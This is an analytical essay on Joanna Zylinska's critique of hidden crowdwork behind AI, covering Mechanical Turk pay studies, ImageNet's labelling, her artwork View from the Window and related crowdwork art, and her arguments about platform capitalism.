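# Joanna Zylinska on crowdworkers, hidden labour and the capitalism behind AI

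## Zylinska, Mechanical Turk and the workers who label data

Joanna Zylinska is a media philosopher, artist and curator at King's College London. She has written on photography, bioethics and human extinction, and her short book *AI Art* (2020) discusses the pictures and music that people make with artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 she hired 100 crowdworkers for an artwork through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace, open from 2005 to 2026, where firms and researchers paid people to do very small tasks at their own computers, such as tagging a photograph, filling in a survey or transcribing a recording. Some of that work was used to train computers to recognise objects. In the book's acknowledgements, Zylinska credits MTurk's "legion" of workers with "the more critical direction this book has ended up taking".

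Zylinska adopts the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's thesis of originary technicity, which holds that humans came into being together with their tools, so her criticism does not come from a wish to protect people from machines. In the interview *We Have Always Been Artificially Intelligent* (Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann, 2021), she lists flint, fire, clothing and language among these technologies and concludes that there never was a pre-technological human. She also argues that if human thinking developed through such devices, intelligence is itself the product of a technical relation, and so humans have always been "artificially intelligent".

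That last step is less well supported than the thesis it rests on. "Artificial" in "artificial intelligence" normally means that somebody built the thing. A reader can accept everything Stiegler holds about flints and still think that a brain and a computer program differ in the way that matters. But Zylinska's argument about labour needs only the weaker claim that people and tools have always developed together. If they have, a story in which "they" arrive from outside and replace "us" starts from a false picture of "us", and the useful questions are about particular technologies, such as who made this one, who gains from it and who is left out. She tells Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann that not all systems are "born equal". Policing and education are both technologies in her broad sense, but people encounter them on very different terms. She still held this view of people and tools in 2024,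 when she wrote in *After AI Art* of an "AI loop" in which humans and AI emerge together.

### How a task passed through Mechanical Turk

The marketplace took its name from a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen showed at European courts in the late eighteenth century. A figure in a turban sat above a display of machinery, and a human chess master hidden inside supplied the moves. Amazon called its service "artificial artificial intelligence". In her book, Zylinska thinks Amazon uses the phrase "unironically", but in the interview a year later she takes it for an inside joke about labour not even worth automating. The parallel with the automaton is inexact, because von Kempelen fooled his paying audience, whereas the firms that used MTurk knew they were buying human work. The workers were hidden only from the people who used the finished product.

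Amazon called each unit of work a human intelligence task, or HIT, and the buyer a requester. The requester wrote the instructions, set the price and chose how long a worker could hold the task. The requester could also limit who was eligible, for instance to workers with an approval rate above 95%. The task appeared in a list, often as one of a large batch that many people worked through at once. Amazon told workers that accepting a task started a timer. When the time ran out, the task became available to other workers. Until then, the worker could submit an answer or return the task undone. Returning it earned nothing, but Amazon promised that it would not affect the worker's rating.

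Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) restates the policy that requesters had 30 days to approve or reject submitted work, and that work they had not reviewed by then counted as approved. Workers got no money for rejected work. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) points out that a rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which could close off later tasks or even lead to a ban. Requesters saw each worker as a number, and approved answers went into a dataset beside thousands of others, without the workers' names. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* defined both workers and requesters as participants in a site. Because workers counted as independent contractors, requesters owed them no minimum wage.

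Zylinska puts the usual price at "0.01 to 0.25 cents per task", which can hardly be right. The median submitted task in Hara and colleagues' data took 41 seconds. At a quarter of a cent per task, a worker who never paused would make about 22 cents an hour, an eighth of their lowest estimate of the median wage. She almost certainly means dollars, or 1 to 25 cents; elsewhere in the book she seems to make the same slip when she prices a poem at "0.17 cents". The error makes the pay look a hundred times lower than it was, though it was still low. The corrected range fits the "few cents each" in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Some tasks paid much more. CloudResearch, a company through which researchers recruited MTurk workers, reports average payments of $1.02 to $1.50 per task on its own service between 2016 and 2020, a figure that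 includes long and complicated studies.

### What the workers did for ImageNet

Zylinska's main example of how AI depends on these people is ImageNet, a database of about 14 million labelled photographs for training and testing image recognition. Its makers ran a yearly contest on part of it from 2010. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples, and many researchers date the present wave of AI from that win. The error rate in classifying images fell from 28% to 3% over the life of the contest, according to Fei-Fei and Deng (2017), two of the database's builders, in their slide presentation *Where have we been?*

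Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the categories for *ImageNet* from WordNet, a lexical database that sorts English nouns into some 80,000 concepts. They entered each concept's synonyms into several image search engines, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and gathered an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept. Only about one in ten search results showed the right concept, so workers on MTurk had to check them. Each worker saw a set of candidates with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object, such as a Burmese cat.

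People made mistakes and disagreed, especially about Burmese cats. The team therefore had several workers judge the same picture, and varied the number by concept. At least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample, and the team used the results to calculate how likely a picture with a given set of votes was to be correct. With two yes votes and no objections, a picture was 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. The team collected votes on the remaining pictures until the likelihood passed a fixed threshold. A separate group of people checked 80 of the finished categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correct.

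Strictly speaking, these workers checked labels rather than assigning them. Each label came from WordNet, and a worker on MTurk either confirmed that it fit the photograph or didn't. The workers had no say in the categories, and each person's judgement was kept only as a contribution to a probability.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, and her student Jia Deng first considered using undergraduates. They assumed 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three checks per picture and a speed of two pictures a second. That comes to 600 million seconds, or 19 years of nonstop work for one person. They also considered letting software do part of the sorting, but a machine-generated dataset can only match the best algorithms of its day, and they wanted to improve on those. Crowdsourcing solved the problem. On a slide headed "A Godsend Emerges", Li and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167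 countries between 2007 and 2010.

In Zylinska's version, ImageNet began as 10,000 labelled images in twenty classes and was launched at a modest poster presentation in 2009, then grew because Li's team hired 50,000 MTurk workers in 2007. The hiring that enlarged the database cannot have come two years before the small version appeared. She is right about the 2009 launch, and her workforce figure is roughly right, though it covers several years of recruitment rather than one. But the database that Deng and colleagues presented in 2009 already held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and they had built it with MTurk.

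She may have mixed in details from PASCAL VOC, an earlier recognition contest run by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, which Fei-Fei and Deng name as their inspiration. Its 2007 edition had 9,963 images in 20 classes, according to Voxel51's *VOC-2007*. Zylinska's source for the launch was a talk that Li gave in London in September 2019, where the older contest could easily have come up. This is a guess, but the numbers match very well. The correction doesn't harm her argument and probably helps it, because crowdworkers contributed to ImageNet from its first public version, whereas she describes a modest early version built without them.

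Zylinska concludes that the workers' labour became part of ImageNet's "black box", the engineer's term for a device whose inner workings its users cannot see. But the use of this labour was public knowledge in the field, even if the workers' identities were not. Deng and colleagues mention MTurk in their abstract and describe the voting in detail, though their explanation omits how much workers were paid per vote. The 2017 slides end by thanking 34 people by name, followed by "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". Zylinska also calls MTurk's part in the history of machine learning "somewhat obscured", which is more accurate than her black box metaphor.

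### Who the workers were and what they earned

Zylinska relies on Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis's *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018) for the size of the workforce. The three computer scientists posted a short survey on MTurk every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. Each copy went to one worker, took about 30 seconds and paid 5 cents, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

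To estimate how many people they had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use for counting animals. Catch *n*₁ animals, mark them and let them go. Later catch *n*₂ and count the *m* that carry a mark. If every animal is equally easy to catch, the population is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The survey reached 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, and 593 of them answered both times, which gives a population of about 13,400. But some workers are far easier to reach than others. Those who spend all day on the site tend to turn up in both months, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate much too low. After allowing for these differences, Difallah and colleagues estimated that the survey had missed about 78% of the workforce, having reached 39,461 of some 178,800 people. A more cautious method gave a minimum of 97,579, close to the "at least 100K" that Zylinska quotes.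 About 2,450 workers were available at any given moment.

Zylinska also repeats Difallah and colleagues' figures by country, 75% from the United States and 16% from India. These come from raw counts of survey responses. Indian workers were more likely than others to respond, so Difallah and colleagues put their true share at 10% to 14%. The mix also varied by time of day, with Americans making up about 45% of respondents at 10 a.m. GMT and about 90% at midnight. This workforce was less global than the one that built ImageNet, perhaps because Amazon restricted sign-ups from abroad in 2012. It was not especially poor either. The American workers had a median household income of about $47,000, compared with $57,000 for the country.

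Hara and colleagues measured Mechanical Turk workers' hourly pay with a browser plug-in that workers chose to install. It logged when they accepted, submitted or returned each task. The logs cover 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 people between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how one counts overlapping tasks and the pauses between tasks. Only 111 people, 4.2%, averaged more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

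Unpaid time can push a rate that low. Difallah and colleagues' survey paid 5 cents for 30 seconds, or $6 an hour. A worker who spends another 30 seconds finding the survey earns $3 an hour. If she also loses a minute to a task with a broken form and has to return it, she earns $1.50 an hour, although no requester has paid less than the advertised price.

Of the 143,981 hours in the logs, workers lost 45,778, nearly a third, to tasks they later returned. Short gaps between tasks took up about 4,600 hours. Zylinska knows the study through an article in *The Atlantic*, where Hara begins with the hours people spend looking for tasks and waiting for pages to load. In his logs, returned tasks took up about ten times as many hours as the short gaps. The gap figure understates the time spent searching, though, because the calculation treats any gap longer than a minute as the end of a working session.

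Requesters rarely refused to pay, approving 99.4% of the work for which the plug-in recorded a decision. But that figure may understate the effect of rejection, because workers who feared it could return a task to protect their rating. As Hara and colleagues suggest, some of the harm from rejection is probably counted in the unpaid hours.

The $2 figure has held up well as a description of pay on MTurk, with some qualifications. The plug-in's users were self-selected, and half of them logged about six hours or less, so newcomers weigh heavily in a median that counts each worker once. But the median across tasks was also low, at $1.77 to $3.18 an hour, which newcomers alone cannot explain. The average requester paid $11.58 for an hour of submitted work, but a comparatively small number of requesters posted low-paid tasks in enormous quantities.

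The $2 figure covers every kind of task, which is more awkward for Zylinska because labelling may not have been the worst paid. Transcribing text from images brought a median of $1.13 an hour, while judging and sorting tasks, which included putting images into categories, brought $8.94. She sets the $2 wage close to the story of ImageNet, but Hara and colleagues' logs begin four years after ImageNet's hiring ended, so they do not cover what its workers earned.

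### After Mechanical Turk

Amazon permanently closed MTurk on 30 September 2026 and gave requesters until 30 October to decide on work already submitted. The closure also removed MTurk workers from Amazon's own data-labelling tools. The only reason Amazon gave was an "assessment" of its services, The Next Web reports. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' advocacy group Turkopticon, says the site had long been in decline, as Amazon put fewer resources into it and workers left for competitors. She started this work in 2008 while on maternity leave and made it her full-time job in 2012, after losing another job, so that she could care for her son. She says it provided meaningful income with flexible hours. Zylinska, who repeats the label "virtual sweatshop", is scathing about "flexibility" as a selling point of such work. Flexibility was a real advantage for Pawloski, though the pay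 may still have been poor.

By then AI was doing some of the work, partly because the workers themselves used it. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland in which up to 46% of MTurk workers were using AI models to complete their tasks. That figure is an upper estimate of how many workers used AI and doesn't measure how much labelling AI can now do unchecked. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk, which let humans beat AI* links the closure to AI tools that outcompete services of this kind. Demand for human labelling has not collapsed. The Next Web reports that the market for labelled data has grown, and that Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit the people who help to train models. These newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, whereas MTurk offered short tasks to anyone for a few cents each. For example, a programmer or a doctor may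 rate a chatbot's answers in her own field, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model.

Hara and colleagues' wage estimate can't be assumed to apply to these workers, because it describes an open market a decade ago in which any requester could post a two-cent task. A firm that sells expertise has to pay enough to attract experts, but its customers' fees don't show what its workers earn, and The Next Web gives no wages for any of the three companies. The legal status that kept MTurk workers outside minimum-wage law may change in any case. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers microtask platforms, gives member states until December 2026 to adopt national rules on platform workers' employment status and their management by algorithm.

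## View from the Window and other art made by crowdworkers

In 2018, Zylinska hired a hundred people through MTurk for her artwork *View from the Window*. She asked each of them to take one photograph of the view from a window of the room they were in, or of the next room that had one. She told them that the task was part of a research and art project on human and machine creativity, and asked them to make the picture beautiful by their own idea of beauty. They could edit it, but they could not send stock photographs, pictures from the web or old pictures of their own. She expected the job to take a minute or two. She wanted the picture to be made almost automatically, by people short of time using phone cameras with most of the decisions built in.

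Workers took up the whole batch almost at once. Zylinska rejected 20% of the first submissions, which were stock photographs or had broken download links, and reopened the task until she had a hundred pictures. She then arranged them in pairs in an automated photobook. To her, some seem to show American suburbs and others possibly India or Latin America, but she can only guess from the signs, buildings and plants, since MTurk identified its workers by number.

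She calls the result a group portrait of the workers' locations, though not a comprehensive one, because it depended on who was online when she posted the task. The mix of nationalities on MTurk changed with the time of day, so posting at another hour could have produced a rather different portrait.

Two artists had already done nearly the same thing, though Zylinska's survey of MTurk art mentions neither. Yuri Pattison began *outsourced views* in 2013, paying workers for a photograph or short video from the window nearest their workspace. He layered the photographs over video of landscapes with quiet ambient sound (George 2013). In 2016 Mandiberg, in *View from the Window at Work*, paid 25 cents for each picture and arranged them in grids. Pattison says he chose windows because MTurk's terms forbade requesters to ask for personal information, and a view offered some evidence of where and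 how the workers lived. Zylinska added the request for beauty and a link to the beginnings of photography.

### What the photographs cost

Zylinska says she set the pay at double the US living wage. Her book prints the line "Total HIT value: $35" among the photographs. If that covers the hundred accepted pictures, each worker got 35 cents, which comes to $21 an hour at one minute per picture and $10.50 at two.

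No US law sets a living wage, and estimates differ by place and household. If she meant the $15 an hour that American campaigners were demanding at the time, double would be $30, and 35 cents would pay for only 42 seconds of work. Double the federal minimum wage of $7.25, which she quotes elsewhere in the book, is $14.50. At that rate, 35 cents pays for 87 seconds, near the middle of her estimate. So she probably meant the minimum wage, which is a lower standard than a living wage.

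The $35 may also include Amazon's commission. Cabinet's *Inside the Mechanical Turk* gives this as 20% on each transaction, and from 2015 Amazon added another 20% for tasks given to ten or more workers. A hundred payments of 25 cents plus 40% come to exactly $35. Mandiberg also paid 25 cents, which is one minute's pay at $14.50 an hour, rounded up to a whole cent. Zylinska doesn't confirm this reconstruction. If it is right, her workers earned $15 an hour when they took one minute and $7.50 when they took two, so only the quickest got double the minimum wage.

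On either reading, she paid far more than the $2 an hour typical of MTurk, if her estimate of the time was right. But she reports no measured times. A worker had to read the instructions, perhaps change rooms, take a beautiful photograph and upload it somewhere with a working link. A later version of the window task, sinanatra's *Who is working for Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, sent people to a Google form because MTurk did not accept photographs directly. If Zylinska's task took five minutes, 35 cents works out at $4.20 an hour. Well-meaning requesters do misjudge how long tasks take. For *What do crowd workers think about creative work?* (2020), Oppenlaender, Visuri and colleagues surveyed workers on two platforms, found that the questionnaire took longer than they had estimated, and paid bonuses to bring everyone up to at least a minimum wage.

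The workers whose pictures Zylinska rejected earned nothing, and there were twenty of them if the first batch numbered a hundred. Her rejection rate was more than thirty times the 0.6% in the logs of Hara and colleagues. An open request for photographs may attract more junk than a survey does, and she had clear grounds for refusing stock pictures. Rejecting work for a broken link was harsher, because the worker may well have taken the photograph as asked.

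How much a rejection lowered a worker's approval rate depended on how many tasks she had already done. Oppenlaender and colleagues accepted only people with a rate above 98%. After one rejection, a worker needs fifty approved tasks to exceed that rate, because forty-nine approvals out of fifty is exactly 98%. A rejection would barely change the rate of someone with thousands of approved tasks, but a newcomer could lose access to better work because a 35-cent photograph was rejected.

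Amazon's participation agreement, which Oppenlaender and colleagues quote, gave the requester all ownership of the work as soon as the worker performed the task. The worker also waived "all moral or other proprietary rights", and moral rights usually include the right to be named as the author. Since the transfer depended on performance and the clause doesn't mention payment, requesters could apparently keep even work they had rejected.

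### Niépce's window and undigital photography

Zylinska's *View from the Window* takes its title from Joseph Nicéphore Niépce's *View from the Window at Le Gras* (1826 or 1827), usually treated in histories of photography as the first photograph. Niépce coated a pewter plate with bitumen and exposed it for eight hours at his country house in Burgundy. The sun crossed the sky during the exposure, so the picture shows buildings lit on both sides, which no one at the window could have seen at any one moment. For Zylinska, this makes photography partly nonhuman from the start. She likewise sees the pictures in her own project as made by the worker, the phone and the platform together.

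The window has several meanings for Zylinska. It brings the outside in, and it shows that somebody is inside looking out. In some pictures a frame, a curtain or a mosquito net shows a little of the room. She also means the windows of a computer interface and the worker's screen, and describes the workers as framed by nested windows that "hold them together and keep them apart". That description fits MTurk well, because thousands of people did the same tasks without meeting. The pun on software windows adds less, since it applies equally to anyone with a computer.

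Zylinska calls this kind of work "undigital photography". She borrows "undigital" from another name for computational photography, in which software builds much of the picture and can alter focus, lighting or framing after the exposure. She keeps the idea that a photograph can be changed after someone takes it, and extends it to labour, so that reframing a worker's picture means asking who took it, for whom and at what price. MTurk workers do digital tasks with machine-like efficiency, but their photographs contain traces of bodies and places, which interrupt the impression that a machine did everything.

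"Undigital photography" is an awkward label for pictures that people took on phones and sent over the internet. But it fixes a weakness in Zylinska's earlier idea of "nonhuman photography", which covers images that are not of, by or for humans, such as satellite pictures. A reader could easily take that phrase to mean that nobody worked on them. *Photography After Capitalism* gives Google Street View as a good example of nonhuman photography, in a chapter titled "Google Street View Car Drivers Are Human Too". The idea of undigital photography includes the drivers' work.

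### Sheep, a banknote and some poems

Other artists varied in how much freedom they gave MTurk workers and how much they told them about the purpose of the work. For *The Sheep Market*, Aaron Koblin asked workers to draw a sheep facing left and assembled the drawings into a huge digital tapestry. For *10,000 Cents*, he had each worker paint a small section of a $100 bill without knowing what it belonged to. The title refers to the ten thousand pieces, which at a cent each cost as much as the note is worth. This reproduces the division of labour on MTurk perhaps too faithfully, since the people who checked pictures for ImageNet at least knew which object they were looking for.

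In *The Middle Finger Response* (2013), Guido Segni asked workers to raise a middle finger to their webcams. The subtitle describes them as crowd workers of the world "united in a gesture". Segni requested the gesture and paid for it, so the photographs can't show whether the workers felt the defiance it suggests. Andy Baio took a more direct approach, asking workers to photograph themselves holding a sign that gave their reason for doing this work.

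Nick Thurston's *Of the Subcontract* (2013) is a book of poems that MTurk workers wrote to order, presented with their pay and the time they spent. The critic McKenzie Wark subcontracted the foreword too, paying a ghost-writer in Pakistan $75 to write it. Several of the poets write about the deal itself. One asks, "Would you do work for this measly amount?" Another describes writing a poem "For you to take it and make it your own", which is in effect a summary of the participation agreement. Zylinska sees the book as a lesson in materialism, because readers can't enjoy a poem without also seeing the conditions under which somebody wrote it. In the afterword, Darren Wershler applies the criticism to art as an institution, in which a single author gets the fame while many others do the labour. Zylinska also sees these workers as a sign of where employment in general is heading.

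By 2024 Zylinska had also discussed Mimi Onuoha's *The Future is Here!*, a series of digital cartoons in a London exhibition about AI and care. She describes them in *After AI Art* as showing the homes of the anonymous workers who tag data for AI. These are the kind of rooms from which the hundred photographers took their pictures for *View from the Window*. The cartoons are also closer to her subject because they depict people labelling data, whereas the photographers did a task that Zylinska invented.

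### Whether such art exploits the people in it

Artists invited strangers to contribute to their work long before MTurk. In the surrealist André Breton's game *Exquisite Corpse*, several people assembled one text or picture. Zylinska points out that people joined such games for fun, whereas many MTurk workers need the money. She sharply criticises artists who ease their consciences by thinking they offer workers a creative break from dull tasks.

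She cites two critics of Koblin. Laboral, a Spanish art centre, holds that the exploitation of creative labour is built into *The Sheep Market*, although it credits the work with questioning how people's intelligence becomes a commodity. M.C. Elish, writing in 2010, objects that projects like *10,000 Cents* leave Mechanical Turk as an economic system untouched. Better pay partly answers Laboral's objection but not Elish's, since a generous requester still uses the platform, pays its commission and accepts its rules. Zylinska concedes much of this, writing that her project could be seen as perpetuating unfair labour conditions by validating Amazon's platform.

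Her reply relies on the art historian Claire Bishop's (2012) idea of "delegated performance", art in which hired people perform their own social or economic category, such as class, age, disability or occupation. Bishop argues that, at its best, such art suspends the ordinary norms of labour and makes them a source of perverse pleasure, which can teach participants and viewers about how capitalism turns people into commodities. She therefore does not dismiss all of it as small-scale exploitation. She adds that people "relentlessly exceed the categories under which they have been recruited".

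Bishop was not writing about MTurk, and her defence does not apply well to it. Performers in a gallery face their audience and can improvise, sulk or walk out, but the hundred photographers never met theirs. Zylinska also did not suspend the norms of their labour, since she kept the fixed price, the anonymity and her power to refuse payment. The workers who most plainly exceeded their category were arguably those who sent in stock photographs, and she rejected them. Bishop surely means something better than cheating, but the example shows how little room the task left for anything unexpected.

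An artist can change the terms of crowdwork as well as display them. Agnieszka Kurant made *Assembly Line* from parts of MTurk workers' selfies, and when a piece sells, the workers receive a share through the platform's bonus system, according to *Assembly Line (Compensating AMT labor)*. Elish's objection still applies because the project uses Amazon's marketplace.

Zylinska makes a stronger claim for her own project, that it "returns agency and pleasure to the workers". It did give them a little agency, because they chose the view and decided what counted as beautiful, whereas ImageNet's workers could only vote on somebody else's category. There is no testimony about their pleasure, since neither Zylinska nor the Burlington Contemporary reviewer, who reads the work as being about the depersonalisation of digital labour, quotes any of the hundred workers.

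The nearest evidence comes from Oppenlaender and colleagues' survey of 215 people who had done creative tasks on MTurk or Prolific, a similar platform. Some enjoyed unfamiliar tasks and sought them out. Of the 143 who wrote about what they had learned, about 30% mentioned insights into their own personality, and a fifth had developed their creative skills or realised that they were creative. But those who worked on the platforms professionally mostly avoided creative tasks, because the time and reward were hard to predict. Workers also complained of unfair rejections where the judgement was subjective. The survey excluded anyone with a low approval rate, which probably ruled out many of those with the worst experiences. Some of Zylinska's photographers may well have enjoyed the task, though those who depended most on MTurk had the most reason to be wary of it.

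Zylinska could easily have asked the crowdworkers for their opinions. For *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* (2017), Mankar, Shah and Lease posted a dummy task telling workers that they could not do it because it paid less than their local minimum wage, and invited comments. Among those with an opinion, two-thirds of the Indian workers favoured barring workers from such tasks and two-thirds of the Americans opposed it. An artwork that speaks for crowdworkers in general has to address this disagreement, which a hundred photographs of views from windows cannot show.

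### What making the labour visible achieves

Zylinska calls *View from the Window* an indictment of inhumane labour practices. Yet two chapters earlier she doubts that exposure changes much. Her example is Trevor Paglen, an artist who has photographed secret military bases and surveillance cables. For *Sight Machine* (2017) he filmed a string quartet in concert and projected computer-vision software's analysis of the players. She finds something "romantically futile" in his efforts to unveil hidden systems. People already know that Amazon, Google and Facebook watch them, and very few leave, which counts against the classic Marxist view that people who see an injustice will act against it. It is hard to see why viewers of *View from the Window* would be more likely to act than Paglen's audience.

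Evidence from requesters, who knew about low pay because they set it, gives her doubt some support. Most of the requesters Mankar and colleagues asked supported a minimum wage for tasks, but only 20% said they would enforce one.

Critical art also has the problem of reaching people who already agree with it. Grba (2022) makes this complaint in *Deep Else* about *Zombie Formalist*, an installation that satirises the market for digital art. Viewers who miss the satire see two screens of mildly attractive patterns. *View from the Window* runs the same risk, because its political point depends on knowing who took the pictures and for how much, and without a caption viewers see only views from windows. In *The Mechanical Turkness* (2024), a later essay on art about crowdsourced labour, Grba again identifies several problems that limit the political effect of such art.

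But exposure sometimes works. Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford showed the racial bias in ImageNet's pictures of people in their exhibition *Training Humans* (2019–20), and Grba reports that ImageNet removed 600,000 images as a result. Crawford and Paglen had a specific complaint about one database, and the small team that ran it could act on the complaint. The removal didn't help the workers who had checked those images. *View from the Window* makes no comparable demand of Amazon, such as a minimum price per task or an appeal against rejection.

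Turkopticon, which Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built and have maintained since 2009, exposed requesters instead, by letting MTurk workers review them. Irani and Silberman say in *Stories We Tell About Labor* that it began as an activist tool for workers. It did not depend on moving a gallery audience, because a worker who read there that a requester had rejected a fifth of the submissions could skip the task.

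## From crowdwork to a critique of capitalism

Turkopticon helped workers avoid bad requesters on one website, but Zylinska objects to the economic system behind the website, which she calls by many names. In *AI Art* she writes of neoliberalism and of platform capitalism, whose main players are Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. In the interview with Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann she adds "corona-capitalism", the economy of the pandemic, when much office work moved onto Zoom. By 2023 she was speaking of "global digital capitalism" to Vertedor, in *Talking to Joanna Zylinska. The artificial intelligence in artistic creation*. The terms in her book on photography and AI, *The Perception Machine* (2023), include "high-tech capitalism", "extractive capitalism" and "hypercapitalism".

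"Computational capitalism", meaning an economy organised through computers and data, would describe most of this fairly well. *Informatic Labor in the Age of Computational Capital* uses a similar term but makes a bolder claim, that capitalism was, in hindsight, already a computer, which Zylinska's argument about labour doesn't depend on.

Her labels refer to different businesses. Amazon took a commission on work that people did for each other through MTurk, which is a plain case of platform capitalism. "Surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term, refers to firms that profit from records of what people do. A company can run either business without the other, but Zylinska switches freely between the labels, which makes her argument look more unified than it is. One can reconstruct the argument in four steps from several chapters of *AI Art*. First, MTurk gives employers their ideal workforce.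 Second, the same conditions are spreading to other jobs. Third, people also work for technology firms without pay, by supplying data. Fourth, art that these firms sponsor helps to keep everyone from objecting.

### From Mechanical Turk to the university

Nick Thurston, who commissioned the book of crowdworkers' poems, describes MTurk workers as an "elastic staffing pool". An employer can hire a thousand of them in the morning and none in the afternoon, and owes them nothing beyond the agreed fee. He says that workers are distinguished only by their efficiency ratings, much as computers are by their processing power. Zylinska concludes that MTurk represents the ideal of labour in an age of global capital and is also a "premonition of things to come" for most workers in most careers.

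It was an ideal only for some kinds of work. MTurk suited tasks that a requester could explain in a paragraph and check cheaply, though checking still cost something, as it did with ImageNet. A hospital that needs the same nurses every night would find an elastic pool a nuisance. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms hire employees because it is expensive to find and bargain with an outsider for every job. Platforms reduce that expense, so firms should buy more kinds of work by the piece, but there is no reason to expect them to buy all work that way.

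Zylinska finds the same underpayment among Uber and Deliveroo drivers, shop assistants on zero-hours contracts (which guarantee no minimum hours) and casual academic staff. She places them all in a gig economy "bankrolled by Silicon Valley capital". That description fits Uber, but shops and universities hire their own casual staff and would do so without Silicon Valley.

The media theorist Gary Hall calls the academic version "the uberfication of the university". In the near future he described in 2016, people become "entrepreneurs of the self" who make money from a spare room or even a walk, while a few owners control the software and decide prices, wages and who gets the work. Darren Wershler, in his afterword to Thurston's book, thinks poets and professors, whose tasks can also be given to somebody else, can point to the change but have not found a way past it.

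A university can keep a professor but weaken her contract, pay somebody cheaper to do her job, or give it to a program. Zylinska expects all three but tends not to distinguish between them. She tells Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann that there is always another MTurk worker who will teach the class or write the film review "cheaper and faster". In the book she says algorithms can surely replace artists and professors, at least for a while, with online courses of rehashed material that "will do". The distinction matters because a union that can bargain over casual contracts may have little to offer somebody whose employer no longer needs a person for the task.

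### Unpaid data and pacifying art

For *Lauren!*, the artist Lauren McCarthy installed networked cameras, microphones, switches, door locks and taps in volunteers' homes. She watched the volunteers and ran their homes as a human version of Amazon's Alexa, turning on lights and advising people on whether they needed a haircut. The volunteers expected technical tricks, but she mostly did things they could have done themselves. Zylinska notices that the loss of privacy starts to feel weird only when the spy is human. She also takes McCarthy to suggest that "we are all unpaid labourers in the AI industry", because people who use such devices supply the data that improve them.

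In *Lauren!*, McCarthy does the work, while her volunteers just live at home and ask for things. The piece is a sort of domestic Mechanical Turk, so it illustrates crowdwork better than it illustrates unpaid data supply.

Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler give Zylinska firmer support. In 2018 they traced the minerals, labour and data behind a voice assistant's response to a simple request, which takes vastly more resources than a person needs to flick a switch. They also point out that Facebook's users train neural networks with their behaviour, voices and tagged pictures.

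Tagging a friend in a photograph resembles work on MTurk, since a person looks at a picture and tells a computer what is in it, but most data collection is less like work. When a phone records its owner's walk to the shops, she does nothing for the phone company that she wouldn't have done anyway. Her walk is an example of what Zuboff calls "behavioural surplus", data that a firm collects beyond what it needs to run its service. In Zylinska's summary of Zuboff, surveillance capitalism treats human experience as raw material, which makes the walker a source of material rather than a labourer. This distinction affects the remedy, because wages might make sense for the tagging, but the walker probably just wants the phone to stop recording her.

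*The Perception Machine* also contains a better account of what users lose. Zylinska quotes the media scholar Sy Taffel, who follows Stiegler in describing a "proletarianization of the user", in which knowledge moves from people into machines that firms own. Google's Pixel 3 phone, for example, builds a photograph from fifteen frames, so its owner needs to know much less about exposure. Craftsmen long ago made the same complaint about factories, and it holds whether or not the user counts as an unpaid worker.

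Zylinska thinks art is part of the reason people tolerate the hidden labour and capitalism behind AI. Mike Tyka, a Google scientist, made some of the first large artworks with the company's DeepDream software, which finds eyes and puppies in ordinary photographs. Mario Klingemann, known for portraits that morph into one another, was an artist-in-residence at Google Arts & Culture. Zylinska considers much of this art a glorified version of the phone game *Candy Crush* that serves as publicity for its sponsors.

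She draws on two philosophers to explain the effect on viewers. Franco "Bifo" Berardi uses "neurototalitarianism" for a condition in which people receive so many stimuli that they panic and can't reason fast enough to keep up. Byung-Chul Han's "psychopolitics" is a form of power that works through pleasure instead of prohibition, so people willingly exploit themselves, for instance by chasing likes or better fitness-tracker scores.

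Zylinska offers no evidence that AI art produces either panic or pleasure, which are rather different conditions. She also reports that the public quickly got bored with DeepDream, which is odd if such art sedates people, though she regards boredom and the craving for one more click as the other side of the "fun". In *The Perception Machine* she is kinder to audiences. She denies that users are mere "dupes" and defends the distracted viewers of television and TikTok, who comment on what they watch and remix it. By 2024 she wanted to move on from the early AI art and from her own criticism of it. Her point about sponsorship still holds after these revisions, because it does not depend on how the art affects viewers. Many of the crowdworkers put up with MTurk because they needed the money.

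### Fair pay, regulation and public institutions

Zylinska's demands are modest compared with her diagnosis. She tells Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann that a good life requires fair pay and boundaries between labour and leisure. In the conversation with Vertedor, she prefers regulation to the ethical principles that technology companies write for themselves, because companies can show that they have "considered" bias or hate speech and then carry on as before until the European Union, the US Congress or trade unions tell them to stop. She treats labour practices and the unauthorised use of artists' work as matters for politics and policy. In *AI Art*, Zylinska defends public universities, art schools, museums and state-owned galleries as places that need not follow the logic of "innovation, profit and capital". She rejects Han's remedy, a retreat into silence that he calls "idiotism", in favour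 of Berardi's hope that the world's cognitive workers will build a common technical platform.

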